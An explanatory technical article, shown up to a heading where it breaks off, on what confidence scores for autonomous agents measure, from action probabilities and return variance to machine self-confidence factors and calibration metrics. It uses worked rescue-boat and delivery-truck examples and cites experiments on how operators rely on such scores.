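# Decision confidence scores as a measure of transparency in autonomous agents, and what they mean to human operators

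## Learned agents, operators and confidence scores

A confidence score is a number or label that an autonomous agent attaches to a decision to indicate how sure it is. A drone controller may put 0.9 beside a proposed flight path. A language-model agent, which carries out tasks on a computer by writing text and commands, may report that it is "80% sure" before it deletes a file. Designers add such scores because the systems behind them are hard to inspect. Nobody can read the millions of adjustable numbers in a neural network, but the operator, who oversees the agent and can accept, reject or override its decisions, can read a percentage in a second. Whether the score makes the agent transparent, roughly meaning that a person can understand and predict what it does, depends on what the score measures and what the operator can do with it.

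### An agent with a route to propose

A rescue service might send an uncrewed boat to people in trouble at sea. A learned agent would propose a route, and an operator would have 25 seconds to accept it or choose an alternative.

The time limit and the odds in this example come from an experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), in which 131 students each completed 200 missions at a simulated control station. On every mission, a decision aid called the Recommender proposed one of two uncrewed vehicles as Plan A. The students weighed travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, and had 25 seconds to accept Plan A or switch to Plan B. Plan A was the better choice on 75% of missions. The researchers set that rate, so the Recommender was not a learned agent, but a person using a learned agent faces the same task.

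The terms for describing the agent come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines them as follows. At each step, the agent observes a *state*, which in the boat example is the boat's position and fuel, the weather, and the casualties' last known location. It then selects an *action*, such as taking the long route north of the headland or the direct one through the shoals. The environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number for how good or bad the result was. Suppose the designers give 100 points for reaching the casualties and subtract 1 point for each minute at sea.

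One reward is a poor guide, since a route that starts well may end on a rock. The agent therefore estimates *value*, the total reward to expect from this point on. For an action u in a state x, the value is

Q(x, u) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards that follow the action, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards further off. With γ = 1 the sum for the boat is short. If the northern route takes 24 minutes and succeeds nine times in ten, its value is 0.9 × 100 − 24 = 66 (charging the full time even for a failed trip). If the direct route takes 10 minutes and succeeds seven times in ten, its value is 60. Nobody gives the agent these odds. In the simplest method it makes many trips, usually in simulation, and averages the rewards that followed each choice. The estimates are only as good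 as the trips behind them, and a sea unlike any in training still yields a number.

The *policy* is the learned rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. The softmax rule, which Gammelli and colleagues use in an exercise, is one way to build a policy from values. It gives each action a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where the constant β sets how strongly the policy favours the best action. With values of 66 and 60, the northern route gets a probability of 0.65 if β is 0.1, and 0.998 if β is 1. The boat's chance of arriving by that route is 0.9 in both cases. A designer could label any of these three figures "confidence" on the operator's screen.

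### Approving, watching, taking over

How much the agent may do alone is a choice separate from its capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes this point about language-model agents and grades autonomy by the role left to the person, with approver and observer at the two highest levels. (It reserves "operator" for someone who does most of the planning, a narrower sense than the one used here.) The same boat, with the same policy, could sail under any of three arrangements.

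Under approval, the boat stays in harbour until the operator presses "accept", and it does not launch if 25 seconds pass without a response. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this operator a gate, because the process produces no decision without them. Under a veto, the operator is a switch, and the boat leaves after 25 seconds unless they have stopped it. An influential older scale of automation places the two arrangements at adjacent levels, 5 and 6, which treats a veto as slightly more automated than an approval. Baum and Laux object that the person's causal role differs in kind. The boat example supports their objection, since a distracted operator blocks every rescue under approval but permits every bad route under a veto. In both cases the operator still has time to act before the route takes effect, the stage of oversight that the European Union's data protection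 supervisor treats as the most consequential (EDPS, 2025).

In takeover on request, by contrast, the boat sails and steers itself, and the operator may be busy with something else until they have to take control. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe this as handover, in which a person steps in when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. They consider the transfer safe only if that person is sufficiently aware of the situation.

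A confidence score serves a different purpose in each role. An operator who approves routes needs help deciding whether to accept a route and how much of the 25 seconds to spend checking it. In unaided practice, the students in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues chose the better plan on about 83% of missions and took about 14 seconds to make a correct choice, more than half the time available. An operator with a veto may be watching several boats at once, so the score should show which of them to look at. In the takeover role, software often reads the score before any person does. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists confidence below a threshold among the signals on which an agent halts and asks for human input. The operator may see only the alarm and never the number, so the score's usefulness depends on whether low scores come before failures and early enough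 to help.

An operator's actual role can also differ from the assigned one. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if operators approve everything out of habit, the agent has more autonomy than its configuration implies. It proposes testing approval by how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject, and whether they catch harmless but wrong proposals planted by testers. For handover, it proposes measuring how accurate the trigger is and how long the person needs to reach competent control. A confidence score could do well on one set of measures and badly on the other.

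### Accepting right advice and refusing wrong advice

Reliance means acting on the agent's decision, whereas trust is a state of mind, and the two do not always match. In *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of how an agent can influence a person's trust, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) recommend targeting reliance itself. They cite an experiment in which feedback on a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust, but their behaviour did not match it.

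The same survey applies two older terms from Parasuraman and Riley's work on automation to learned agents. Misuse is relying on an agent too much, and disuse is relying on it too little. For a single decision, misuse means accepting wrong advice and disuse means rejecting correct advice. Accepting correct advice is called a hit, and rejecting wrong advice is called a correct rejection.

Suppose two operators, Mara and Jonas, each judge the same 100 routes, of which 75 are right and 25 wrong.

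| Outcome | Mara | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right route (hit) | 60 | 69 |
| Refuses a right route (disuse) | 15 | 6 |
| Refuses a wrong route (correct rejection) | 20 | 15 |
| Accepts a wrong route (misuse) | 5 | 10 |

Jonas makes 84 good choices and Mara 80, so he looks like the better judge of routes. To check that, one has to separate skill from habit, and signal detection theory does so. Psychologists use it to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who look for errors in a system's output. It needs two rates: H, the share of right routes that the operator accepts, and F, the share of wrong routes that the operator accepts. From these come sensitivity, d′, which measures how well the operator tells right advice from wrong, and bias, c, which measures the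 lean towards agreeing or refusing whatever the quality of the advice:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. A d′ of zero means no ability to discriminate, and a negative c means a tendency to accept. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the same formulas but defines a "hit" as an error caught. This change leaves d′ the same but reverses the sign of c, so c is easy to misread when comparing studies.

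Mara's acceptance rates are 0.80 for good routes and 0.20 for bad ones, which give d′ = 1.68 and c = 0. Jonas's are 0.92 and 0.40, which give d′ = 1.66 and c = −0.58. He is no better than Mara at telling good routes from bad, but he accepts routes more readily. Because the agent is right three times in four, this makes him correct more often. However, if accepting a bad route does more than 1.8 times as much harm as refusing a good one, Mara's record is better.

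The formulas fail for an operator who accepts every proposal, because z(1) is infinite. Tatasciore and colleagues avoid this by replacing a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases. On the 100 routes above, this correction would give such an operator a d′ of 0.42, even though they don't distinguish right proposals from wrong ones. Small values of d′ therefore need some caution, as do values based on only a few wrong proposals.

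Real operators vary widely on both measures. In the experiment, students who saw no confidence score and only a sparse account of the Recommender's reasoning accepted 85% of right plans and refused 72% of wrong ones, with an average d′ of 1.79 and c of −0.23. They made about 82 good choices in 100, roughly what they had managed alone in practice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found that people leaned the other way, towards refusal, in *Beyond AI advice*, which pooled more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Putting those pooled rates into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, which is weak discrimination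 and a marked reluctance to accept.

Part of the contrast comes from which decisions each study counts, and a figure for bias means little without that information. Berger and colleagues count only cases in which the person already disagreed with the AI, whereas Tatasciore and colleagues count every mission, including the many on which the advice presumably matched what the student would have chosen anyway.

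### What a 75% success rate leaves open

An operator who knows that the agent is right 75% of the time can expect about 25 of every hundred routes to be wrong. The figure is the same in a calm sea and in a storm, however, so the operator cannot use it to tell which routes to refuse.

A score for each decision might help an operator tell which decisions to check. For 67 of the 131 students, the Recommender's advice came with a label, "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and the training explained that these meant 90% and 60%. Each label appeared on 50 of every 100 missions. The advice was right on 45 of the "highly confident" missions and 30 of the "somewhat confident" ones, so the total was still 75. Suppose the boat's agent labelled its routes the same way and requested a takeover whenever it was only "somewhat confident". The operator would get 50 calls per 100 routes, 20 for wrong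 routes and 30 that were unnecessary, and another 5 wrong routes would go ahead without a call. This filter is crude, but an agent that reported 75% every time would give no basis for choosing which routes to refer to the operator.

The constant 75% would nonetheless be calibrated, meaning that the score matches the success rate, because 75% of the decisions turn out right. Conversely, inaccurate scores can be useful. If an agent displayed 99% and 80% where the true success rates were 90% and 60%, an operator who had learned the pattern could sort routes just as well as with the true rates. Whether a score makes an agent transparent to its operator therefore depends on two separate questions, whether the score is true of the agent and whether it gives the operator information they can use in the time available.

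In the experiment, the confidence labels matched the success rates because the researchers had assigned them that way. A learned agent's confidence scores are not guaranteed to match its success rates. The scores often come from the same training as the agent's decisions, so a situation that the training did not cover can make both unreliable.

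## What a confidence score refers to

Nobody can check a score against a success rate without knowing what the score refers to. A designer could label any of three figures "confidence" for the boat's northern route. Two of them, 0.65 and 0.998, measure *action confidence*, which is how strongly the policy prefers the chosen action to the alternatives. The third, the 0.9 chance of arrival, is *outcome confidence*, the estimated probability that the task will succeed if the agent carries on. Designers also call several other quantities "confidence", and one can be high while another is low for the same decision.

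### Two decisions at sea

Suppose that the boat's agent meets two situations. In open water, it approaches an island with a clear passage on either side. Passing to the north has an estimated value of 10.0, passing to the south 9.8 and turning back 2.0, and either passage gets the boat to the casualties 97% of the time. In the shoals, a storm has caught the boat among rocks. Pressing on has a value of 2, anchoring −3 and turning round −4. Pressing on is the best action, but it succeeds only 30% of the time. (The rewards are on a smaller scale than before, and the success rates are simply assumed.)

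The easiest score to display is the *action probability*, because many policies already produce it. Under the softmax rule it is

π(u | x) = e^(Q(x, u)/T) / Σᵥ e^(Q(x, v)/T),

where the sum runs over all the available actions v. The temperature T is the inverse of the constant β used earlier, so a high temperature spreads the probability more evenly. At T = 1, the open-water values give 0.55 for north, 0.45 for south and almost nothing for turning back. In the shoals, pressing on gets 0.99. The operator's screen would show 55% for a decision that can hardly go wrong and 99% for one that usually ends in failure.

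More training would not fix this mismatch, because the formula causes it. Softmax depends only on the differences between values, so if every value in the shoals fell by 100 points, the probability of pressing on would still be 0.99. The score therefore leaves out the level of the best value, which separates a good position from a hopeless one. The score also depends on the units of reward. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) points out that designers can rescale an agent's rewards in infinitely many ways without changing its behaviour. Multiplying all the boat's rewards by ten leaves the best action in every state unchanged but raises the open-water probability from 0.55 to 0.88.

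*Policy entropy* summarises the whole spread of probabilities in one figure:

entropy = −Σᵥ π(v | x) ln π(v | x).

Entropy is zero when the policy puts all its probability on one action and reaches its maximum (1.10 for three actions) when all are equally likely, so low entropy means high action confidence. The *value gap*, Q(x, u₁) − Q(x, u₂), is the difference in value between the best action and the runner-up. It is the expected reward the boat would lose by taking the runner-up. Under softmax, the gap divided by T is the logarithm of the ratio between the two actions' probabilities, so a display with both the gap and the action probability would give an operator nearly the same information twice.

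People may read an action probability as the chance that the action is right because they are used to classifiers. When software labels a photograph as one of ten animals, exactly one label is correct, so a label's probability can also serve as an estimate of the chance that it is correct. A choice between actions need not have exactly one right answer. Two of the actions are fine in open water, and arguably none is in the shoals.

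### Scores that look ahead to the result

A value is an average, and an average hides the spread of results behind it. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, measure that spread by the variance of the return R, the total discounted reward from now until the end of the task:

Var(R) = E[R²] − (E[R])².

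They treat high variance as low confidence, and their agent calls on a human expert when the variance passes a threshold.

The agent already learns E[R], which is Q. It can learn E[R²], written M, in much the same way. The return is the immediate reward r plus the discounted return from the next state, r + γR′. Squaring that sum and averaging gives

M(x, u) = r² + 2γr E[Q(x′, u′)] + γ² E[M(x′, u′)],

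where x′ is the next state and u′ the action that the policy takes there. The variance is then M − Q². The recursion resembles the Bellman equation, by which agents learn the value of one state from the value of the next, so an agent can update both estimates from the same trips. (The paper prints the middle term without the r, but the algebra requires it.)

The boat's northern route can serve as a quick check. The trip can be treated as a single step that deducts 24 points and leads to a 90% chance of 100 points. The later return then averages 90 and its square averages 9,000, so M = 576 − 4,320 + 9,000 = 5,256. Subtracting the square of the route's value, 66², leaves a variance of 900, or a standard deviation of 30 points. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of 46 points for the direct route. The fixed deduction for the trip lowers the value without changing the spread, as it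 should.

Singi and colleagues tested the recursion on small grid worlds with a slippery floor, where the agent moved in the intended direction with a probability of 0.45 and in a random direction otherwise. They compared the learned variances with variances measured by running the same policy many times. On a map full of traps, the five states with the highest learned variance included four of the five with the highest measured variance. On a map with a risky shortcut, the two rankings shared only one of their top five states, but six of their top ten. An agent limited to five calls would have placed most of them well on the first map and badly on the second.

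Low variance means that the result is predictable, but the predictable result may be failure. Suppose that the best action in either of the boat's situations returns about 10.4 points on every success and −1.6 on every failure, which fits both values. The standard deviation is then 2.0 in open water and 5.5 in the shoals, so the score is correctly higher in open water. But if the chance of success in the shoals fell from 30% to 3%, the standard deviation there would also fall to 2.0, and the score would be as high for a nearly certain wreck as for open water.

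The *estimated probability of task success* avoids that problem because a higher value always means success is more likely. The agent can estimate it by running its policy in a simulator many times and dividing the number of successes by the number of runs. It can also learn the probability as a value: if success earns 1 point, everything else earns nothing and γ is 1, then Q is the chance of success. With 300 successes in 1,000 runs, the sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points, but that figure doesn't account for errors in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out the rocks, the agent is estimating its chance of success in an environment without them.

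To find out how much of an estimate rests on thin experience, designers train several copies of the agent from different random starting points and measure their disagreement:

disagreement = (1/N) Σᵢ (Qᵢ(x, u) − Q̄(x, u))²,

where Qᵢ is the value from copy i and Q̄ is the average over all N copies. If five copies put the value of a route through an unfamiliar estuary at 10, 8, 3, 1 and −2, their average is 4 and the standard deviation is 4.4, so the average means little. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty *epistemic*, as opposed to the *aleatoric* uncertainty of a world that is random even to someone who knows it perfectly. On the slippery floor, well-trained copies would agree exactly on how risky a step beside a trap is, so the variance of the return would be high and the disagreement close to zero. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, since copies that learned in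 the same faulty simulator can all be wrong together.

For the best action in each situation, the scores come out as follows. Disagreement is missing because one agent's values do not determine it.

| Score for the best action | Open water | Shoals |
|---|---|---|
| Action probability | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Policy entropy (from 0 to 1.10) | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Value gap | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Standard deviation of the return | 2.0 | 5.5 |
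| Probability of success | 0.97 | 0.30 |

### Which number an operator would want

An operator who can only approve or cancel needs the score in the bottom row. If they saw action probabilities instead, they would spend their 25 seconds on the choice of passage at the island, where the slightly worse option loses only 0.2 points, and would approve the move that takes the boat into the rocks.

The case is less clear for an operator who can change the boat's course. In the shoals, the agent's alternatives are worse than its chosen action, since anchoring would lose 5 points and turning round 6. The operator can learn this from the value gap, but not from the success probability of 0.30, which alone may look like a reason to override. The operator needs both numbers to see that an action outside the agent's repertoire may be needed, such as sending a helicopter.

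A large gap also means that a wrong action would do more harm. Israelsen and colleagues describe work on "critical states", bottlenecks where an agent's expected reward is most sensitive to a wrong action and extra attention may be needed. By that measure, the decision at the shoals is critical, unlike the choice of passage round the island. The 5-point gap at the shoals produces an action confidence of 0.99, but it also makes a mistake there, by the agent or the operator, the most harmful. A designer who hid high-confidence decisions to save the operator's attention would therefore hide the critical ones.

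An operator who sees an unlabelled percentage can't tell what it refers to, and what they should do next depends on the answer. The same is true when an agent states its confidence in words, such as "80% sure".

### Machine self-confidence and its five factors

A probability of success also does not specify what counts as success. If the boat arrives after six hours, a rescue service and a freight company might judge the trip differently. *Machine self-confidence* makes this judgement explicit, because it is the agent's assessment of its own competence for a whole task against a standard that a person has set.

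Israelsen and colleagues credit the term to Hutchins and colleagues, who in 2015 had designers set by hand how confident a system should be in each situation. This method does not cover situations the designers didn't anticipate. The same year, Kuter and Miller had a planning program look for events that would make its plan fail and rate itself by how many contingencies the plan could survive, but this worked only in a world whose rules the program already knew. In 2016, Aitken and colleagues proposed a way for an agent to compute the score from the components of its own decision. Their method, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), splits self-confidence into five factors.

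The standard example is a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts through a network of roads while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. Roadside sensors give some information about where the gang is. An operator sees the map and decides, before the truck leaves, whether to send it or cancel. In this setting the five factors answer these questions:

| Factor | Question about the truck | Worked-out computation |
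|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Is the agent solving the task that the operator meant? | None |
| Model and data validity | Do the roads and the gang behave as the agent's model predicts? | None in general |
| Solver quality | Does the agent plan as well as a planner with more computing power would? | Yes |
| Outcome assessment | How do the likely results compare with the least a person would accept? | Yes |
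| Historical performance | How have this delivery and similar ones gone before? | None |

### Scoring outcomes against a person's standard

To assess outcomes, the agent simulates its policy from start to finish thousands of times and records the total reward z of each run. A person supplies z\*, the lowest total they would accept. The agent then averages how far its runs exceed the standard and how far they fall short of it:

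UPM = average of max(z − z\*, 0)

LPM = average of max(z\* − z, 0)

outcome assessment = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

The names stand for upper and lower partial moment and come from finance, where analysts use their ratio to judge an investment against a target return. The score runs from −1, when every run falls short, to +1, when every run exceeds the standard. (The general version raises both moments to a power that makes the scale steeper or flatter around zero.)

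In the basic version of the problem, the truck loses 100 points for each step on the road, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 for arriving. To meet a standard of z\* = 0, it must arrive uncaught within ten steps. Israelsen and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trips on a typical map and found that the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through. The score was negative because the map was too hard, even though the agent was following the best possible policy. On a map with no way round the gang, the score was −1, and it rose as they added escape routes.

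The score can be negative even when success is more likely than failure. Suppose the truck arrives after four steps in 60% of runs, earning 600 points, and the gang catches it after three steps in the other 40%, losing 1,300 points. Then UPM is 360, LPM is 520 and the score is −0.18. An operator who read the score as a probability of success, rescaled or not, would misunderstand it.

Israelsen and colleagues defend this difference. They argue that a high probability of success may be only a high probability of barely succeeding, and that an engineer would not call such a design confident. Their formula only partly captures this point, because the size of the margin affects the score only when some runs fall short. A truck that is certain to beat the standard by one point scores +1, as does one that is certain to beat it by 500. A moderately positive score may also come from either frequent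 small gains with rare heavy losses or frequent small losses with a rare large gain.

The score can depend heavily on the standard. In the shoals, where a success returned 10.4 points and a failure −1.6, a standard of 0 gives the boat a score of +0.47. Raising the standard to 5 lowers the score to −0.48, so the display goes from fairly confident to fairly unconfident even though the boat, the sea and the policy have not changed. In open water, the same change lowers the score only from 0.99 to 0.93. A shift like the one in the shoals is reasonable if the standard expresses what the operator needs, but misleading if the standard came from someone else and the operator does not know it. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that a dispatcher, the owner of a bakery or a city official might each supply a standard, but they concede that finding evaluators who know enough to set one objectively could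 be a major undertaking.

Israelsen and colleagues argue against using the agent's own values without a standard, because a value averages good and bad outcomes together, in units that the designers adjusted until the agent behaved well. An operator cannot tell whether a value of 66 is good. Their standard has some of the same problems, since it is also a sum of reward points. The penalty for each step leads the truck to take risks to save time, and they acknowledge that the score therefore reflects how well the truck reaches the goal quickly more than how well it evades the gang.

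Later versions move away from reward points. One counts only whether each run beats the standard, not by how much. On the −1 to +1 scale, its score is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of success. In another, a person sorts the possible results into classes from worst to best and marks the lowest acceptable class, and the agent weights each class by its distance from that mark. Draper, an engineering company that worked on these methods with the University of Colorado, describes a mission in which a drone had to collect data from a radio tower without an adversary detecting it. The assessment covered detections, data collected and battery life. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* applies the sorted-outcome version to an uncrewed aircraft with several targets to observe, and reports that the scores captured changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve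 the outcomes that mattered.

### Comparing the agent with a better planner

An outcome score assumes that the agent will follow a sensible policy. On a large map, finding the best policy takes more computing power than a truck can carry, so the agent approximates it. The truck's planner, or *solver*, is Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves to a fixed depth and picks the opening move that leads to the best results. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, introduced a score for how good the approximation is, called solver quality. They compare solver quality and outcome assessment to an athlete's judgement. A very able athlete may know that the match is already lost, which corresponds to high solver quality with a poor outcome assessment. A weak and naive athlete may misjudge the state of the match.

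The researchers compare the rewards from the agent's policy with those from a *trusted solver*, a slower planner with more time and memory. They use this solver because the best policy is unknown. They compare rewards because every policy produces them, while a move-by-move comparison fails because one planner may cover the whole map and the other only the streets near the truck.

Before deployment, the trusted solver plans routes on many practice maps, and a simulator records its rewards. A neural network learns to predict those rewards from features of the map. In the 2025 work it trained on 341 random road networks and used two features, the number of intersections and the probability that the truck moves where it intends to. When the truck meets a new map, the agent simulates its own policy there, and the network supplies a prediction of how the trusted solver would have done. Let the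 agent's rewards have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and the trusted solver's μ_t and σ_t. The overlap between the two bell curves gives a distance D between 0 (identical) and 1 (no overlap):

D² = 1 − √(2σ_cσ_t / (σ_c² + σ_t²)) · exp(−(μ_c − μ_t)² / (4(σ_c² + σ_t²))).

A distance has no direction and no sense of scale. Two planners that reliably earn 1 point and 2 points have a D of almost 1, but the difference is trivial if rewards elsewhere run from −1,000 to 1,000. The comparison therefore becomes

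q = ± D √f, with f = |μ_c − μ_t| / (highest reward − lowest reward),

where the sign is positive if the agent has the higher average. For the two planners just mentioned, q is only about 0.02. A last step maps q to a scale from 0 to 2, on which 1 means that the agent is as good as the trusted solver, values near 0 mean much worse and values near 2 much better.

If the averages are equal, f is zero and the agent scores 1 however erratic its results are, so a risky planner can get the same score as a steady one. The bell curves are also only a rough fit for a truck that either arrives or gets caught, as Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge.

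In their experiments, the score reflected a change of setting that an operator could easily miss. On a map with 13 intersections, planners that looked 6 to 10 moves ahead did about as well as the trusted one, which looked 9 ahead. On a map with 45 intersections and a trusted planner that looked 25 ahead, planners with depths of 7 and 10 scored very badly. With the same software, a truck with a good record in the small town would have been much less competent in the larger one. Oddly, a planner that looked only one move ahead scored 0.83 on the large map, better than the planners with depths from 4 to 19. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that some foresight made the truck hesitate to avoid the gang and build up time penalties, while the planner with almost no foresight kept driving.

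The solver quality score helps operators interpret the outcome assessment, but the outcome assessment does not affect how far they should trust the solver quality score. In one simulation, every run ended below the standard because the solver had not finished calculating the truck's policy, and the outcome assessment was −1. That forecast was accurate for the unfinished policy, but a finished policy did much better on the same map. An operator who saw only the outcome assessment would blame the roads and cancel, when a little more computing time would have helped.

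### The factors without a computation

Both computed scores are based on the assumption that the agent's model of the world is correct. If the model places the gang on the wrong side of town, the simulated trips will go well, the trusted solver will produce similar results, and both scores will be high. The three remaining factors are supposed to catch such errors.

*Model and data validity* comes closest to having a working method. Statisticians have established tests, at least for simple models, of whether a model could plausibly have produced the records of past trips. Researchers have also used a "surprise index", which flags events to which the model assigned a very low probability, to prompt a robot to reassess itself during a task. But a truck on its first delivery in a new town has no records to test, and finding suitable tests for neural network models remains an open problem.

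For *alignment with user intent*, Israelsen and colleagues separate the question of whether the agent's rewards match the operator's preferences from the question of whether its description of the task includes everything relevant. Existing techniques that infer a person's goals from their behaviour could help with the first. The second is harder, and they know of no technique that can answer it. If the operator cares about speed limits and the agent's description has no variable for speed, no adjustment of the rewards will help.

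*Historical performance* would cover what experience reveals that the model leaves out. In the paper's example, fuel prices rise, and the gang stops chasing trucks and waits in ambush at places that are hard to escape. Other trucks may already have encountered the ambush, but there is no formula for turning their experience into a score. A single overall score is just as hypothetical. The agent might report the lowest of the five factors or list them all.

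*Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, by Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, takes a rival approach. It builds on a method that tracks whether the assumptions behind a robot's algorithms hold while it works, and uses this to predict success or failure. This method targets the errors that FaMSeC's two working scores cannot detect. Israelsen and colleagues reply that a complex agent may rest on a huge number of assumptions, that designers cannot list them all, and that a broken one need not be fatal, because the gang's motorcycles, for example, might break down too. This is a good argument against any claim to completeness, but it does not give FaMSeC a way to check its own model. Israelsen and colleagues also accept that an agent can at best detect what its designers built it to look for.

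### What 255 operators did with the scores

Israelsen tested the two working scores on people for a 2019 doctoral thesis, and several later papers summarise the experiment. The 255 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each saw a series of maps showing the truck, the gang and the destination, and decided only whether to send the truck or cancel. Some saw the outcome assessment, some the solver quality, some both, and a control group neither. The scores appeared as ratings on a simple scale. *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* (McGinley and Ahmed) reports 30 maps per person, while *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) reports 40.

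Participants gained 1 point for a delivery, lost 1 if the gang caught the truck and lost 0.25 for cancelling. If the chance of success is p, sending the truck earns 2p − 1 points on average, which beats cancelling when p is above 0.375. The right decision therefore depended only on outcome confidence. If the boat in the shoals had been one of the cases, a participant who knew its 30% chance of success would have cancelled, while one who saw the 99% action probability would probably have sent it.

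The researchers expected higher scores, more trust and faster decisions. McGinley and Ahmed report a strong positive effect on participants' points, a weaker one on the trust they reported afterwards and a negligible one on decision time. None of these papers includes an effect size, so readers cannot tell how many deliveries the "strong" effect saved. McGinley and Ahmed, like Israelsen and Ahmed, credit the improvement to either factor or both, whereas Israelsen and colleagues write that the group with both reports did significantly better than the other groups. The difference matters to display designers because the second account, if right, would justify showing the second number.

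Israelsen and colleagues read the small rise in trust as a good sign. The deliveries were difficult and the truck often failed, so a large rise would have suggested that people were responding merely to the presence of a reassuring display. That is plausible, but a small change in questionnaire answers has other possible explanations, including that participants barely revised their opinion of the truck. The points are better evidence, because participants could earn them only by sending the truck on the right occasions. However, the experiment tested only the decision whether to send the truck, made before the task began, so it doesn't show whether the same ratings would help someone who has to correct the truck on the road.

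In a 2022 follow-up, Conlon and colleagues compared FaMSeC reports with randomly generated ones, because any rating at all might make people think harder about each case. Another experiment used a physical robot whose successes and failures the participants could see. According to Israelsen and colleagues, both experiments produced findings similar to those of the original study.

McGinley and Ahmed proposed an experiment to test whether operators need more than the rating. In it, a lunar rover collects rock samples among craters and boulders. Its operator can open the score to see the simulated distribution of rewards, with several possible standards marked on it, beside the routes that led to each result. They hypothesized that an operator who could connect a low score to a visible cause, such as a cluster of obstacles, would lose less faith in the rover when it failed.

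## Whether the score matches the success rate

An outcome score, such as the boat's 0.9 chance of arrival, is a forecast, and anyone with a record of past trips can check it. It is calibrated if

Pr(right | score = p) = p

for every value p that the agent issues. The vertical bar means "among the decisions for which", so the formula describes groups of decisions. One wreck on a route scored 0.9 does not refute the score, but 30 wrecks on 100 such routes would.

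"Right" also needs a definition. For a robot or a boat, it usually means that the task succeeded, which an action probability does not estimate. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) reports on a learned controller that chose among 729 actions for a language-model agent. The controller succeeded in 64% of episodes, but its average action probability was 0.0014. The actions had similar values, so softmax gave each a probability of about 1/729.

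### Measuring the gap

Suppose the boat's agent issues three different scores over 100 routes, 75 of which turn out right.

| Score | Routes | Right | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

A *reliability diagram* plots each group's success rate against its score, and a calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points for 0.95 and 0.75 fall below it, because the agent is overconfident, and the point for 0.55 lies above it. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which averages the gaps and weights each by its share of the decisions:

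ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |sₖ − pₖ|,

where group k has nₖ of the N decisions, a success rate of sₖ and an average score of pₖ. For the boat this gives 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.08. The formula drops the sign of each gap, so an ECE of 0.08 could belong to a timid agent as easily as to an overconfident one.

Most agents' scores rarely repeat, so researchers group them into bins before comparing them with success rates. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, warn that the number and width of the bins can change which of two methods looks better. Bins with few trials also show gaps between score and success rate by chance. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. They ran 500 simulated trials per set of tasks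 and used 12 bins, or about 42 trials in each. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time, chance alone moves the success rate in such a bin by about 6 percentage points, so even a perfectly calibrated policy would show an ECE of roughly 0.05.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (scoreᵢ − outcomeᵢ)².

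Lower is better. If the true chance of success is p and the agent reports s, the expected penalty is (s − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when s equals p. An agent therefore cannot improve its Brier score by exaggerating. For the 100 routes the score is 0.1855, and it splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate variance

0.1855 = 0.0073 − 0.0093 + 0.1875.

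Calibration error is the average squared gap between the scores and the success rates. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's success rate and the overall rate of 0.75, so it grows as the score better separates good routes from bad ones. The last part, 0.75 × 0.25, depends only on how often the agent succeeds. A constant score of 0.75 would get 0.1875, only slightly worse than the agent's result, because the agent's overconfidence cancels most of the benefit of sorting the routes.

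### Correcting the numbers after training

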